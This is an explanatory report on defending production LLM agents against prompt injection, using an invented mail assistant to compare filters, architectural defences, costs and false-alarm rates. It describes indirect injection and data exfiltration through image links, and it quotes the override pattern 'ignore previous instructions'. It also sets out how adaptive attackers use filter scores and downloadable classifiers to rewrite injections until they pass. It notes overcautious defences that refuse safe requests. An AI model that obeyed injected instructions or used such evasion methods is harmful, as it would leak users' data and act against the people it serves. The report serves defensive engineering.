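# The costs and benefits of prompt-injection filters and secure architecture in production LLM systems

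## Prompt injection and the two ways to defend a system against it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker gets text into the model's input, and the model follows the instructions in it as though they came from its operator or user. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases, because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted content (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes a model into saying something that embarrasses its vendor. He warns that developers who confuse the two often ignore prompt injection because they think it doesn't concern them.

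A team that ships an LLM product can defend it against prompt injection in two broad ways. It can add a filter, which classifies text or actions as malicious or benign and blocks or flags the malicious ones. Or it can use an architectural defence, a design that limits what injected text can cause, whether or not anyone detects it. Many products combine the two, but they have different drawbacks and fail in different ways.

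### How a production system is put together

In an invented example, a company's mail assistant reads incoming mail, searches internal files and sends replies. It processes 100,000 incoming items a day, ten of which carry an injection.

When an employee asks the assistant to answer a supplier's email, ordinary software around the model assembles one long input. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the developers' standing instructions, then adds the employee's request, followed by the supplier's email. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes joining the outside text to the user's instruction as plain concatenation. The model receives all of it as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

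The model then writes text for the employee, tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request for ordinary software to perform an action, such as searching the file store for a price list. The software runs the search and adds the result to the sequence, and the model continues, perhaps with another tool call to send the reply. An agent is a system in which the model chooses and calls tools in this way until the task is done.

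*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that current models divide the sequence with role tags, which mark a passage as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own earlier text. System prompts outrank user messages, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as instructions. The model learns to follow this ranking, but no code enforces it.

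### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, which developers largely solved with parameterised queries. The programmer passes the command and the values separately, and the database engine never interprets a value as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs have nothing equivalent, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as developers mitigated SQL injection. He prefers to describe an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that a less privileged outsider can trick into using its privileges.

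Experiments support the claim that language models don't reliably separate instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models that were state of the art at the time and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for doing so. Putting instructions in the system prompt and data in the user message was not enough, and neither prompt engineering, prompt optimisation nor fine-tuning produced a model that separated the two reliably and stayed useful. One reason, according to *ASIDE* (2025), is that an ordinary model converts a word into the same numerical representation whether it appears in an instruction or in a document. The paper rotates the representations of data so that they differ from those of instructions, and it reports better separation. A team that rents a model through a vendor's interface can't do this, because it requires changing the model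 itself.

Those nine models are now old, so the newer evidence from Ye and colleagues matters more. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical web text wrapped in different role tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. Even when a whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, the classifiers still identified passages in the style of the model's reasoning as its reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, against 2% for the user role. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where measured role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

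Models do not obey every injected command, however. In one of the same paper's tests, with 100 attacks, most of the models followed a plainly worded injection 0–2% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance to memorised attack patterns, which would explain why a model can score well on a list of known attacks and still fail against a new phrasing. Classifiers of this kind give only indirect evidence of what a model computes, but even without that evidence, it is clear that a developer cannot mark a passage as data and be sure the model will treat it as data every time.

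### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious text. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in content that the system reads for someone else, such as an email or a web page. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The paper singled out email clients with a built-in LLM as a way for injections to spread, since a client that reads and sends mail can pass the malicious text to other inboxes.

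Almost all of the mail assistant's risk comes from indirect prompt injection. Its users are employees with little reason to attack it, but anyone who knows an employee's address can get text to the model by sending an email. An attacker can hide the text from the employee by making it white on a white background or using non-printing characters, though Microsoft notes that a plain text file is enough. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports on a public challenge in which participants wrote emails meant to trigger unauthorised tool calls in a simulated LLM mail assistant, adapting their attacks as they went. Microsoft, which ran the challenge, says that more than 800 people took part and that the resulting dataset contains over 370,000 prompts.

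It is less clear how common such attacks are outside competitions. For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google searched a large public archive of web pages for known injection patterns. It found mostly pranks, attempts to steer search rankings and text meant to keep AI agents away, plus a small number of crude attempts at theft or destruction. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. For email, Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* cites the security vendor Sublime, which says attacks of this kind make up less than 1% of the traffic it sees. The invented rate of ten in 100,000, or 0.01%, is consistent with that figure, but a loose upper bound from one vendor can't confirm it.

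### What a successful injection can do

Microsoft divides the security consequences into two groups. One is data exfiltration, in which the injected text makes the model gather private information and get it to the attacker. The model can do this directly by calling a tool that sends an email. Less obviously, it can output an image link whose address points to the attacker's server and contains the stolen data. The user's browser then sends the data to that server when it automatically fetches the image.

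The other group is unintended actions. An injected mail assistant could send phishing links to the employee's colleagues, and the messages would pass the usual checks against forged senders because they come from the employee's account. Other possible actions depend on the tools the system has. For example, an agent that can run commands could run ones supplied by the attacker.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the set of three conditions that together expose a system to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outwards. The mail assistant meets all three, since it searches internal files, reads mail from strangers and sends replies. An attacker needs to send only one email, asking the assistant to find the current contract prices and include them in its reply. Removing any one of the three conditions would prevent this attack, but each is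 part of what the company wanted from the product.

The trifecta covers unintended actions less well, because deleting a folder requires no external communication. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the third condition to the ability to "change state or communicate externally", and its worked example is a hypothetical mail assistant much like this one.

### Filters and architectural defences

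A filter for the mail assistant would check each incoming email, and perhaps each outgoing tool call, and block anything that looks like an attack. An attacker then has to deceive both the filter and the main model. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that this makes attacks harder, but they call such systems "fundamentally heuristic" and say the systems cannot guarantee that every attack will be prevented.

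According to the same paper, architectural defences rest on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. For the mail assistant, a simple version is a rule in ordinary code that lets it send mail only to colleagues and to addresses an employee has approved, which blocks the email to the attacker even if the model is completely fooled. More elaborate versions include the dual-model design, in which the model that calls tools never reads untrusted text.

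Microsoft makes a related distinction between probabilistic and deterministic defences. A probabilistic defence lowers the chance that an attack succeeds but may miss some attacks. A deterministic defence guarantees, through design choices, that a particular attack will not succeed, even when the system contains unpredictable components such as an LLM. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are available, but says nobody yet knows how to detect injections deterministically.

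So filters are in practice probabilistic, and most architectural defences aim to be deterministic, but there are exceptions. Marking untrusted text with special characters so that the model can recognise it is probabilistic, though it isn't a filter. Requiring a human to approve each email limits what injected text can cause without detecting anything, but it depends on the human paying attention, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. A deterministic guarantee also covers only the outcomes that somebody defined. For example, the rule about approved addresses stops mail to strangers but doesn't prevent an injected email from making the assistant give the employee a false summary.

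Willison objects to filters because of this difference. Vendors advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks, but he writes that in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". Even if attackers never learned from their failures, a filter that stopped 95% of injections would let one through to the mail assistant every two days on average, or about 180 a year.

### How AgentDojo scores a defence

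Comparing defences requires a test that measures both protection and lost function. The most widely used is AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which gives an agent 74 tools across four simulated environments: a bank, a travel agency, the messaging service Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files.

The benchmark's first version has 97 user tasks, such as summarising the day's appointments, and 27 injection tasks, each an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to an outside address. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The workspace environment has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which make 240 pairs, and the four environments together have 629. The benchmark was designed to grow, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it has over 900 pairs. The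 malicious text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email.

Three scores come out:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent solves the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

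Ordinary code computes these by checking the state of the environment, for example whether the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second LLM as a judge because a good injection might hijack the judge too.

The scores need to be read together, because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. In the paper's early results, one defence aborted the agent whenever a detector flagged a tool's output, and false positives cut utility significantly. A crude architectural defence made the model pick the tools it needed before reading any untrusted data and blocked access to the rest. This reduced attack success to 7.5%, but it could not help in the 17% of pairs where the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. Both results are dated, since they concern GPT-4o and the attacks of 2024, but they illustrate the trade-off well.

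AgentDojo's three scores don't measure delay or cost, which a company would want to know. Its attack success rate is a share of test pairs, so it can't be used to forecast results for an inbox where only one item in 10,000 contains an attack.

### The costs to compare

For the mail assistant, seven kinds of cost matter.

| Cost | What it means for the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| Latency | Extra waiting time from each added check or model call |
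| Inference spending | The price of running a filter or a second model on 100,000 items a day |
| False alarms | Clean mail that the filter blocks; each 0.1 percentage point of false positive rate adds about 100 items a day |
| Lost tasks | Legitimate requests that the assistant can no longer complete |
| Build effort | Engineering time before launch |
| Upkeep | Updating filters as attacks change, and rules as the tools change |
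| Expected loss | The damage from attacks that still succeed |

False alarms are a significant problem for filters. When Google ran a naive search of the web for injections, most of the hits were harmless, and many were research papers and articles about prompt injection. The company's own security staff would presumably receive mail with similar content. Filters also need upkeep, and Microsoft says it continually updates its classifier for new techniques.

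Lost tasks are a bigger problem for architectural defences than for filters, because architectural defences work by forbidding actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that their designs stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A practitioner at the security firm Sophos, writing in SC Media, reports that pilot programmes fail when companies constrain agents until they are no longer effective. This is an impression unsupported by figures, but a company that abandons its assistant loses all the tasks the assistant would have done.

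The expected loss per day is a product of three quantities:

$$\text{expected loss} = n \times p \times L$$

Here $n$ is the number of injections that arrive (ten, for the mail assistant), $p$ is the probability that one of them achieves its goal, and $L$ is the average damage when it does. A filter reduces $p$. An architectural defence sets $p$ to zero for the outcomes it rules out and doesn't change it for the others. $L$ is the hardest to estimate, and attack success rates don't include it, because a leaked canteen menu and a leaked takeover plan each count as one success.

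## How a prompt-injection filter works and what it costs to run

One of the ten attacks that reach the mail assistant on an average day is an email of about 6,000 characters from an attacker posing as a supplier. Just past the middle, the attacker uses a sentence in invisible white text to request the current contract prices. A filter can stop this email only if the text passes through it.

### Where the filter can sit

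Developers often start by checking the user's input, which in the mail assistant is whatever the employee types. That makes sense for a public chatbot, whose users may be the attackers. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes one such filter, AdvGuard. It compares each query with earlier ones in the session to recognise attempts to extract the system prompt, and takes 33 milliseconds (ms) per query on average. Its threat model excludes attacks that arrive through retrieved documents or tools, so in the mail assistant it would check the employee's harmless request but never receive the supplier's email.

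A filter on retrieved content would receive the email. The mail server can pass each message to the filter once, on arrival, before anyone asks the assistant about it. Nobody is waiting for an answer then, so a slow filter does little harm.

Alternatively, the filter can check every tool result just before it enters the model's input. This also covers files and search results, which may contain text that somebody pasted in from outside. However, the employee may be waiting while the filter runs, and the filter rescans a file each time a tool returns it unless the developers store the verdict.

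The last place the filter can run is on the output, where it checks the assistant's reply or next tool call. It can look for signs that don't depend on how the attacker worded the injection, such as an unfamiliar address or a link with a long encoded string. But the attack on the mail assistant would leave few such signs, because the assistant would be replying to the person who wrote to it, and prices are normal in a reply to a supplier.

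### From email to verdict

Suppose the company filters mail on arrival. The software first converts the email to plain text, and it must give the filter exactly the text that the main model will later read. If the filter's copy omits the invisible sentence but the model's copy includes it, the filter will score text that doesn't contain the attack.

Next, the software splits the text, because small classifiers accept a limited number of tokens at once, often 512. The supplier's email is roughly 1,500 tokens, so it becomes three pieces. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen openly available filters as their documentation prescribes. For Meta's Prompt Guard models, Liu split long text into 512-token segments and took the highest score of any segment. For most of the others, Liu cut the text off at the filter's limit. A filter that stops after 512 tokens would process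 only the supplier's greeting and opening paragraphs and miss the injection, so the team would have to split the text itself. The pieces should also overlap, in case a cut splits the malicious sentence.

For each piece, the classifier computes two numbers, $z_a$ for "attack" and $z_b$ for "benign", and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_a}}{e^{z_a} + e^{z_b}}$$

If the three pieces score 0.02, 0.97 and 0.04, the email gets the highest of these, 0.97. The software flags the email if the threshold is 0.5, a common default, but lets it through if the threshold is 0.99, which *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) offers as a conservative setting for its own filter.

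A score of 0.97 does not reliably mean a 97% chance of an attack. PIGuard, one of the filters in Liu's test, gave a score of 1.00 to a tool result that contained only the message "Password updated." It is better to choose the threshold from data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of three released filters, runs each filter on benign text and sets the threshold at the score that 99% of that text stays below. This aims for a false positive rate of 1%, at least on that kind of text.

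Finally, the surrounding software has to act on the flag. Prompt Shields, Microsoft's hosted filter, only supplies the verdict, and Microsoft says the application must then block the prompt or take some other defensive action. The mail assistant could do one of four things:

- It could block the email, so that the model never reads it and the employee deals with it by hand.
- It could strip out the piece that scored 0.97 and pass on the rest. This keeps most of the email usable, but a false alarm might silently remove the paragraph with the delivery date.
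- It could warn the employee and ask whether to go on.
- It could log the alarm and carry on, which stops nothing but lets the company measure the filter before relying on it.

An agent can sometimes finish its task even when the filter blocks some of the data it retrieves. In one of Dingeto and Leeney's examples, an attacker has planted a false address in a customer record. The filter withholds the record, and the agent sends its summary to the right person using the information it still has. Liu assumes, more pessimistically, that the whole task fails whenever the filter flags a benign result, whether the software drops the result or stops to ask a human. Liu's assumption is more accurate for an assistant whose task is usually to answer the flagged email.

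### Rules, classifiers, judges and hosted services

The simplest filters are lists of patterns. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) tested several filters on 480 synthetic queries to a programming tutor. Of these, 369 were attacks by students trying to get full solutions. A list of 30 patterns, such as "ignore" followed by "previous instructions", took 0.03 ms per query and raised no false alarms, but it stopped only 112 of the attacks.

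The most common alternative is a small fine-tuned classifier. Developers train a language model, typically with 70 to 400 million parameters, on labelled examples of attacks and benign text. These classifiers run on the company's own machines, and several are free to download. They usually receive the suspect text without the user's request, so they score a sentence like "forward this to the finance team" the same way whether or not the user asked to forward it.

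An LLM judge can take the user's request into account. Liu gave two general-purpose models of 7 and 8 billion parameters the request and one tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the model's first word. Judges need no training, but their accuracy depends heavily on how the question is worded. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four versions of a judge's prompt on about 10,000 texts. Detection rates ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false positives, to 93%, with 18.9% false positives. The version with 93% detection told the model to act as a security analyst, and it flagged 91% of the benign emails in one of the test sets.

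Overcautious checking is also a problem in jailbreak defences. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared eleven such defences on older open models. Self-Defend, which has a model examine each request before answering, was among the best at stopping unsafe requests, but with one of the models it also refused more than half of a set of safe questions that contained sensitive words.

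With a hosted service, such as Prompt Shields or Google's Model Armor, the company sends text to a supplier and receives a verdict, so it does not need to run or train a model. But outsiders have less information for assessing these products, and Liu left commercial services out of the comparison because they are closed. The independent false positive rates below therefore come from open filters and from judges.

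### Latency and price

The measured delays differ by a factor of almost 50,000 between a pattern list and a large model.

| Filter | Where it ran | Latency per item | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 text patterns | Maiorano, hardware unspecified | 0.03 ms mean | None |
| Classifier, 23M parameters | Dingeto and Leeney, one core of an Apple M-series processor | 9.5 ms median | None |
| AgentRedGuard, 142M parameters | Dingeto and Leeney, same processor | 39 ms median, 72 ms at the 95th percentile | None |
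| Prompt Guard 2, 86M parameters | Maiorano, hardware unspecified | 74 ms mean, 86 ms at the 95th percentile | None |
| Llama Guard (8B) and WildGuard (7B) | Dingeto and Leeney, Nvidia A10G graphics processor | 25–50 ms | None |
| NeMo Guardrails, using GPT-4.1 | Maiorano, through Microsoft's cloud | 1,471 ms mean, 4,749 ms at the 95th percentile | $12.50 per 1,000 queries |

"None" means there is no per-item charge, though the company still pays for its own processors. The rows come from different machines and texts of different lengths, so small differences between them mean little. For example, Prompt Guard 2 appears slower than a filter with more parameters, but it is larger than its name suggests, with 279 million parameters according to Liu.

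AgentRedGuard is a filter that Dingeto and Leeney built to check tool results. They argue that users won't notice the 39 ms each check takes because it runs between the tool and the model. That is slightly optimistic, since the model can't continue until the check finishes. If the assistant reads ten items one after another, the checks add a tolerable 0.4 seconds. Ten sequential checks with NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that can use a large model as the judge, would add about 15 seconds.

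A small classifier needs very little computing to check 100,000 emails a day. At 39 ms per email, it uses 65 minutes of one processor core. Processing the emails in batches of 32 cuts this to about 20 ms each, or 33 minutes in total. Even if the average email had to be split into three pieces, one core could keep up with the average load, though the company would want more cores for the Monday morning peak.

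Judges are far more expensive. At Maiorano's $12.50 per 1,000 queries, checking every email would cost $1,250 a day, or about $456,000 a year. That rate is for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and short student questions. A cheaper model would lower the cost, and long emails would raise it.

*Prompt Injection Detection at 100,000 Requests Per Day*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, argues against checking every request with an LLM at the same volume. It says that each check takes 100–500 ms and that one team's checks cost ten times as much as the agent they protected. The story is second-hand and the team is anonymous, so it is weak evidence for the tenfold figure. The post instead recommends running pattern matching first, then a small classifier, and using an LLM judge only on a sample of traffic or for high-stakes decisions.

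The cost of hosted filters falls in between. Microsoft bills Prompt Shields per record, with one record for every 1,000 characters of text or part thereof. A cost guide by the cloud-management firm Turbo360 lists the rate as $0.38 per 1,000 records. If the average email has 3,000 characters, the mail assistant uses 300,000 records a day, which costs $114 a day or about $42,000 a year. Microsoft's free allowance of 5,000 records a month would cover 24 minutes of the assistant's email.

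### What false alarms cost

None of these prices includes the people who deal with the alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are true:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{all alarms}} = \frac{dA}{dA + fN}$$

Here $A$ is the number of attacks (ten a day), $N$ is the number of clean items (99,990), $d$ is the share of attacks that the filter detects and $f$ is its false positive rate. A filter that detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean mail raises 9 true alarms and 500 false ones a day, so its precision is 1.8%. At three minutes per alarm, reviewing them takes about 25 hours of work a day, or three full-time people. At $40 an hour, the reviews cost about $1,000 a day, nearly nine times the fee for the hosted filter.

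This happens because attacks are rare. In the LLMail-Inject challenge, under 1% of submissions achieved the attacker's full goal, and *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) notes that when the events to be detected are this rare, high accuracy is easy to reach but good precision is hard. For the mail assistant, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. If attackers sent a hundred injections a day instead of ten, precision would rise to 15%, but the reviewers would have slightly more work.

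The false positive rate therefore affects the cost far more than the detection rate does. In the next table, the detection rate stays at 90% and the review time at three minutes.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 47% | 1 hour |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% | 5 hours |
| 0.5% | 500 | 1.8% | 25 hours |
| 1.2% | 1,200 | 0.7% | 60 hours |
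| 3.6% | 3,600 | 0.2% | 180 hours |

These are rates per email. A filter that scores an email in pieces has a higher false-alarm rate per email than per piece. If each piece has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, an email split into three pieces has a $1 - 0.995^3$ chance of at least one false alarm, or about 1.5%. In practice, errors within one email are probably correlated, so the true figure would be somewhat lower.

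### Raising the threshold and automating the response

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Maiorano measured this for Prompt Guard 2 on the tutoring queries. At a threshold of 0.031, the filter missed 38.5% of attacks and flagged 3.6% of benign queries. At 0.05 it missed 40.7% and flagged none, and at 0.5 it missed 56.1%. Raising the threshold from 0.031 to 0.05 was therefore worthwhile, but raising it further let more attacks through for no measurable gain. Maiorano concludes that Prompt Guard can't match the paper's own pipeline without false alarms, but that pipeline missed 46.3% of attacks, more than Prompt Guard missed at 0.05.

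However, that test included only 111 benign queries, so 3.6% means four of them. A filter that raises no false alarms on 111 texts could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.7%, or 2,700 false alarms a day for the mail assistant. A sample of that size is too small for a team to pick a threshold for 100,000 emails.

Suppose a higher threshold lowers the mail assistant filter's false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.1% and its detection rate from 90% to 80%. The company saves 20 hours of reviewing a day, but one more attack a day reaches the main model. Whether the higher threshold is worthwhile depends on how often the model follows the injected instructions and on the average damage when it does.

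The company could also stop reviewing flagged mail and block it automatically. This would shift much of the work to employees, who would have to handle 500 clean emails a day by hand. If each email takes them an extra three minutes, the company still loses the same 25 hours, but spread across so many employees that nobody measures the loss. Less time is lost on newsletters and other mail that employees didn't need the assistant for.

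Using a judge as a second stage is more promising. The small classifier scans everything, and the judge checks only the 509 emails it flags, which at $12.50 per 1,000 costs about $6 a day instead of $1,250. If the judge clears 90% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the true ones, that leaves 50 false alarms and about 8 true ones, a precision of 14% and just under three hours of review. Detection falls from 90% to 81%, because either stage can miss an attack. This calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, but a security newsletter that quotes an injection could easily cause a false alarm in both.

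Checking a sample of traffic after the fact is cheaper still. tianpan.co suggests analysing 10–20% of it, but says this isn't enough for agents that can write to critical systems. That includes an assistant that sends email, because the prices would have left the company before anyone looked at the log.

### Published false positive rates

Some filters flag less than 0.5% of ordinary prose. Liu ran the fifteen filters on about 7,500 passages of business email, software documentation and educational web pages. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 0.1% of them. ProtectAI v2, a popular open classifier, flagged 3.8% overall and 1.2% of the emails. At that email rate, the mail assistant would require the 60 hours of review shown in the table above.

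An agent also reads tool results, such as calendar records, search results and confirmation messages, which can look very different from prose. Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, without any model or attacker, so the results were certain to contain no injections. ProtectAI v2 still flagged 30.1% of the 339 results from AgentDojo and 66.9% of the 1,533 from τ-bench. A typical AgentDojo task uses three or four tool results, and each can trigger a false alarm, so 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks had at least one.

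Other filters raised far fewer false alarms on the same data. Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 0.6% in either benchmark, and Horizon-Labs, a 2026 model trained on the kind of text that agents read, flagged none in AgentDojo and 0.7% in τ-bench. Across all fifteen filters, those with many false alarms on one benchmark tended to have many on the other, but their results on prose did not predict their results on either. Both benchmarks are simulations, and Liu expects the absolute numbers to differ in real deployments. They also differed in Dingeto and Leeney's test, where ProtectAI v2 flagged 13.6% of benign tool results, less than half its rate on AgentDojo.

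AgentRedGuard raised no false alarms on those 110 results and one on 404 artificial ones. That is encouraging, but Dingeto and Leeney work for StackOne, which built the filter, and zero in 110 is still consistent with a true rate of up to 2.7%. To establish a rate below 0.01%, a team would need about 30,000 clean items with no false alarms. The mail assistant receives that many in a little over seven hours, so the assistant's operator could run a candidate filter in logging mode for a day or two and get a better estimate than any of these studies provides. Someone would still have to check which of the logged alarms were false and which were real attacks.

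Benign text is hardest to classify when it resembles an attack. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that classifiers had learned to label text malicious just because it contained words such as "ignore", and introduced NotInject, a set of harmless sentences containing such words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran general safety filters on NotInject. Granite's false positive rate rose from 1.8% on sentences with one trigger word to 10.6% on those with three, while Llama Guard 4's rose from zero to 2.7%. The paper's own filter produced no false positives.

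*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) collected harmless texts about security from public sources. Shire and Kim trained classifiers with F1 scores above 0.98 on ordinary test data (F1 combines precision and detection rate, and its maximum is 1), but one of these classifiers flagged about a third of the security texts. They tried every threshold in five training runs, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging 10% or fewer of these texts.

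The texts are a stress test and don't estimate the false-alarm rate in deployment. For the mail assistant, the result matters mostly because it suggests false alarms would be unevenly distributed. If 1% of the company's mail discusses security and the filter flags a third of it, that alone produces about 330 false alarms a day. This is only 0.33% of all mail, but the security team would find the assistant almost useless.

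### Keeping the filter working

To keep a filter performing well after launch, someone has to collect examples of new attacks and retrain the classifier, and each retraining can change the best threshold. Shire and Kim trained the same classifier five times, changing only the random starting point, and the best thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. The F1 score on ordinary test data barely changed between runs, but false alarms on the security texts varied much more. A team that tracked only the F1 score could install an update that raises more false alarms and not find out until employees complain.

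Retraining on past mistakes removes only some false alarms. When Shire and Kim added harmless look-alikes to the training data, false alarms nearly disappeared on test texts written in the same style but largely remained on texts from public sources. They didn't test whether training on examples from those sources would have removed the rest. The company would probably do best to train on its own false alarms, which means paying someone to label them. *CAPTURE* (2025) specialised further, training a separate model for each of three subject areas. A company that did this for its legal, purchasing and personnel mail would have three models to maintain and three thresholds to set.

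A filter can miss many more attacks in a new language. Maiorano's pipeline, which relies heavily on text patterns, let through 25.1% of English attacks and 73.5% of Portuguese ones. Some of the Portuguese attacks had no corresponding pattern, and others got through because of an accented letter. Trained classifiers don't depend as much on exact spelling, so the gap may be smaller for them, but a company should still test its filter in each new language before relying on it.

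A change of file format can matter as much as a change of language. In one of Liu's tests, PIGuard flagged 20.0% of clean tool results when they included field names such as "subject:" and "date:", and 6.7% when Liu removed the names and left only the values. Sheltron, a filter that accepts a label for the source of a text, flagged 85.6% of clean τ-bench results when they were labeled "other" and 4.4% when they were labeled "tool result". Such fixes are free, but the same sensitivity means that a routine update to the mail server or file search could multiply the false alarms. Replacing the assistant's main model could have the same effect if the new model calls different tools or makes them return longer results.

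The team also has to decide what the assistant does when the filter is down. If the assistant keeps running, about 4,200 emails an hour go through unchecked, and an attacker who can overload the filter can choose when this happens. If the assistant stops, users lose it whenever the filter fails. Stopping only delays incoming mail, which can wait in a queue, but an employee in the middle of a task can't wait long for a file. The team faces the same choice when the filter is slow to respond. With the delays that Maiorano measured for NeMo Guardrails, more than one check in twenty would exceed a four-second time limit and count as a failure.

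With a hosted service, the supplier does the retraining. Microsoft trains Prompt Shields on attacks in several languages and can show its alerts in the same console as a company's other security alerts. But the company has to send its mail to the supplier and accept the supplier's limits and prices. According to a guide by the UK government department Defra, a related text-analysis function in the same Microsoft product takes at most 10,000 characters per request, so longer documents need splitting here too. Prices have fallen so far. *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) announced the service at $0.75 per 1,000 text records, about twice the rate that Turbo360 now gives.

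Continual updates can also change the filter's behaviour on a day the customer didn't choose. The company can check for such changes by regularly running a fixed set of its own clean emails through the service. At Turbo360's rate, a daily test with 10,000 emails of average length would cost about $11 a day.

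## How much protection a filter gives

How much a filter protects depends on who writes the attacks. An attacker posing as a supplier may copy an injection from a public website into an email, and a filter trained on similar texts will probably flag it. A more determined attacker will rewrite the email until it gets through. Most published detection rates come from fixed lists of known attacks, so they are weak evidence of how well a filter stops an attacker who rewrites.

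### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

A fixed list of attacks costs little to run and tests every filter the same way, but it doesn't change after developers have trained their filters to recognise the attacks on it. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large collection may also contain the same attack many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

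An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; USENIX Security 2026) tested adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Four of the twelve were stand-alone filters: the open classifiers Protect AI, Prompt Guard and PIGuard, and Google's hosted service Model Armor.

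Each filter was tested on 80 cases from AgentDojo, first against the benchmark's standard fixed attack and then against an automated search, in which a language model revised the injected text using feedback on earlier versions. The search had up to 800 tries per case and needed only one success, so the attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker eventually succeeded. That share is much higher than the share of individual tries that succeeded.

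These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model:

| Filter | User tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The adaptive attack succeeded in at least 90% of cases against three of the filters and in 71% against PIGuard. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the filters would keep any of their modest resistance if tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

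The agent worked almost as well with Prompt Guard as without it, which fits the low false positive rates that Liu measured. But the filter gave little protection against the fixed attack, lowering its success rate only from 30% to 26%.

The filters slowed the attacker down, raising the median number of tries from 13 to between 21 and 46, counting only the cases where the search succeeded. That increase is a nuisance for someone typing by hand but makes little difference to an attacker using a program.

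According to Nasr and colleagues, many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful and no clear attempt to override the user's instructions. A filter strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of legitimate mail, since suppliers' emails are full of polite requests. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either.

The other eight defences, which included special prompts and retrained models, did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded against one retrained model 2% of the time, and the search raised that rate to 96%.

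### What the attacker could observe

After each try, the search received the filter's flag and its confidence score. The score is particularly useful to an attacker because it shows whether a rewrite helped, even when the filter still blocks the message. If the score drops from 0.97 to 0.80, the attacker knows that the latest change helped, which the flag alone would not show.

If the company running the mail assistant uses an open classifier, an attacker who guesses which one can download it, test messages in private and send only the version that passes, without needing the company's own filter scores. An attacker can also open an account with a hosted filter, though testing there is less private, and Microsoft's free allowance is enough for many attempts. The attacker would still have to guess the company's threshold, system prompt and main model.

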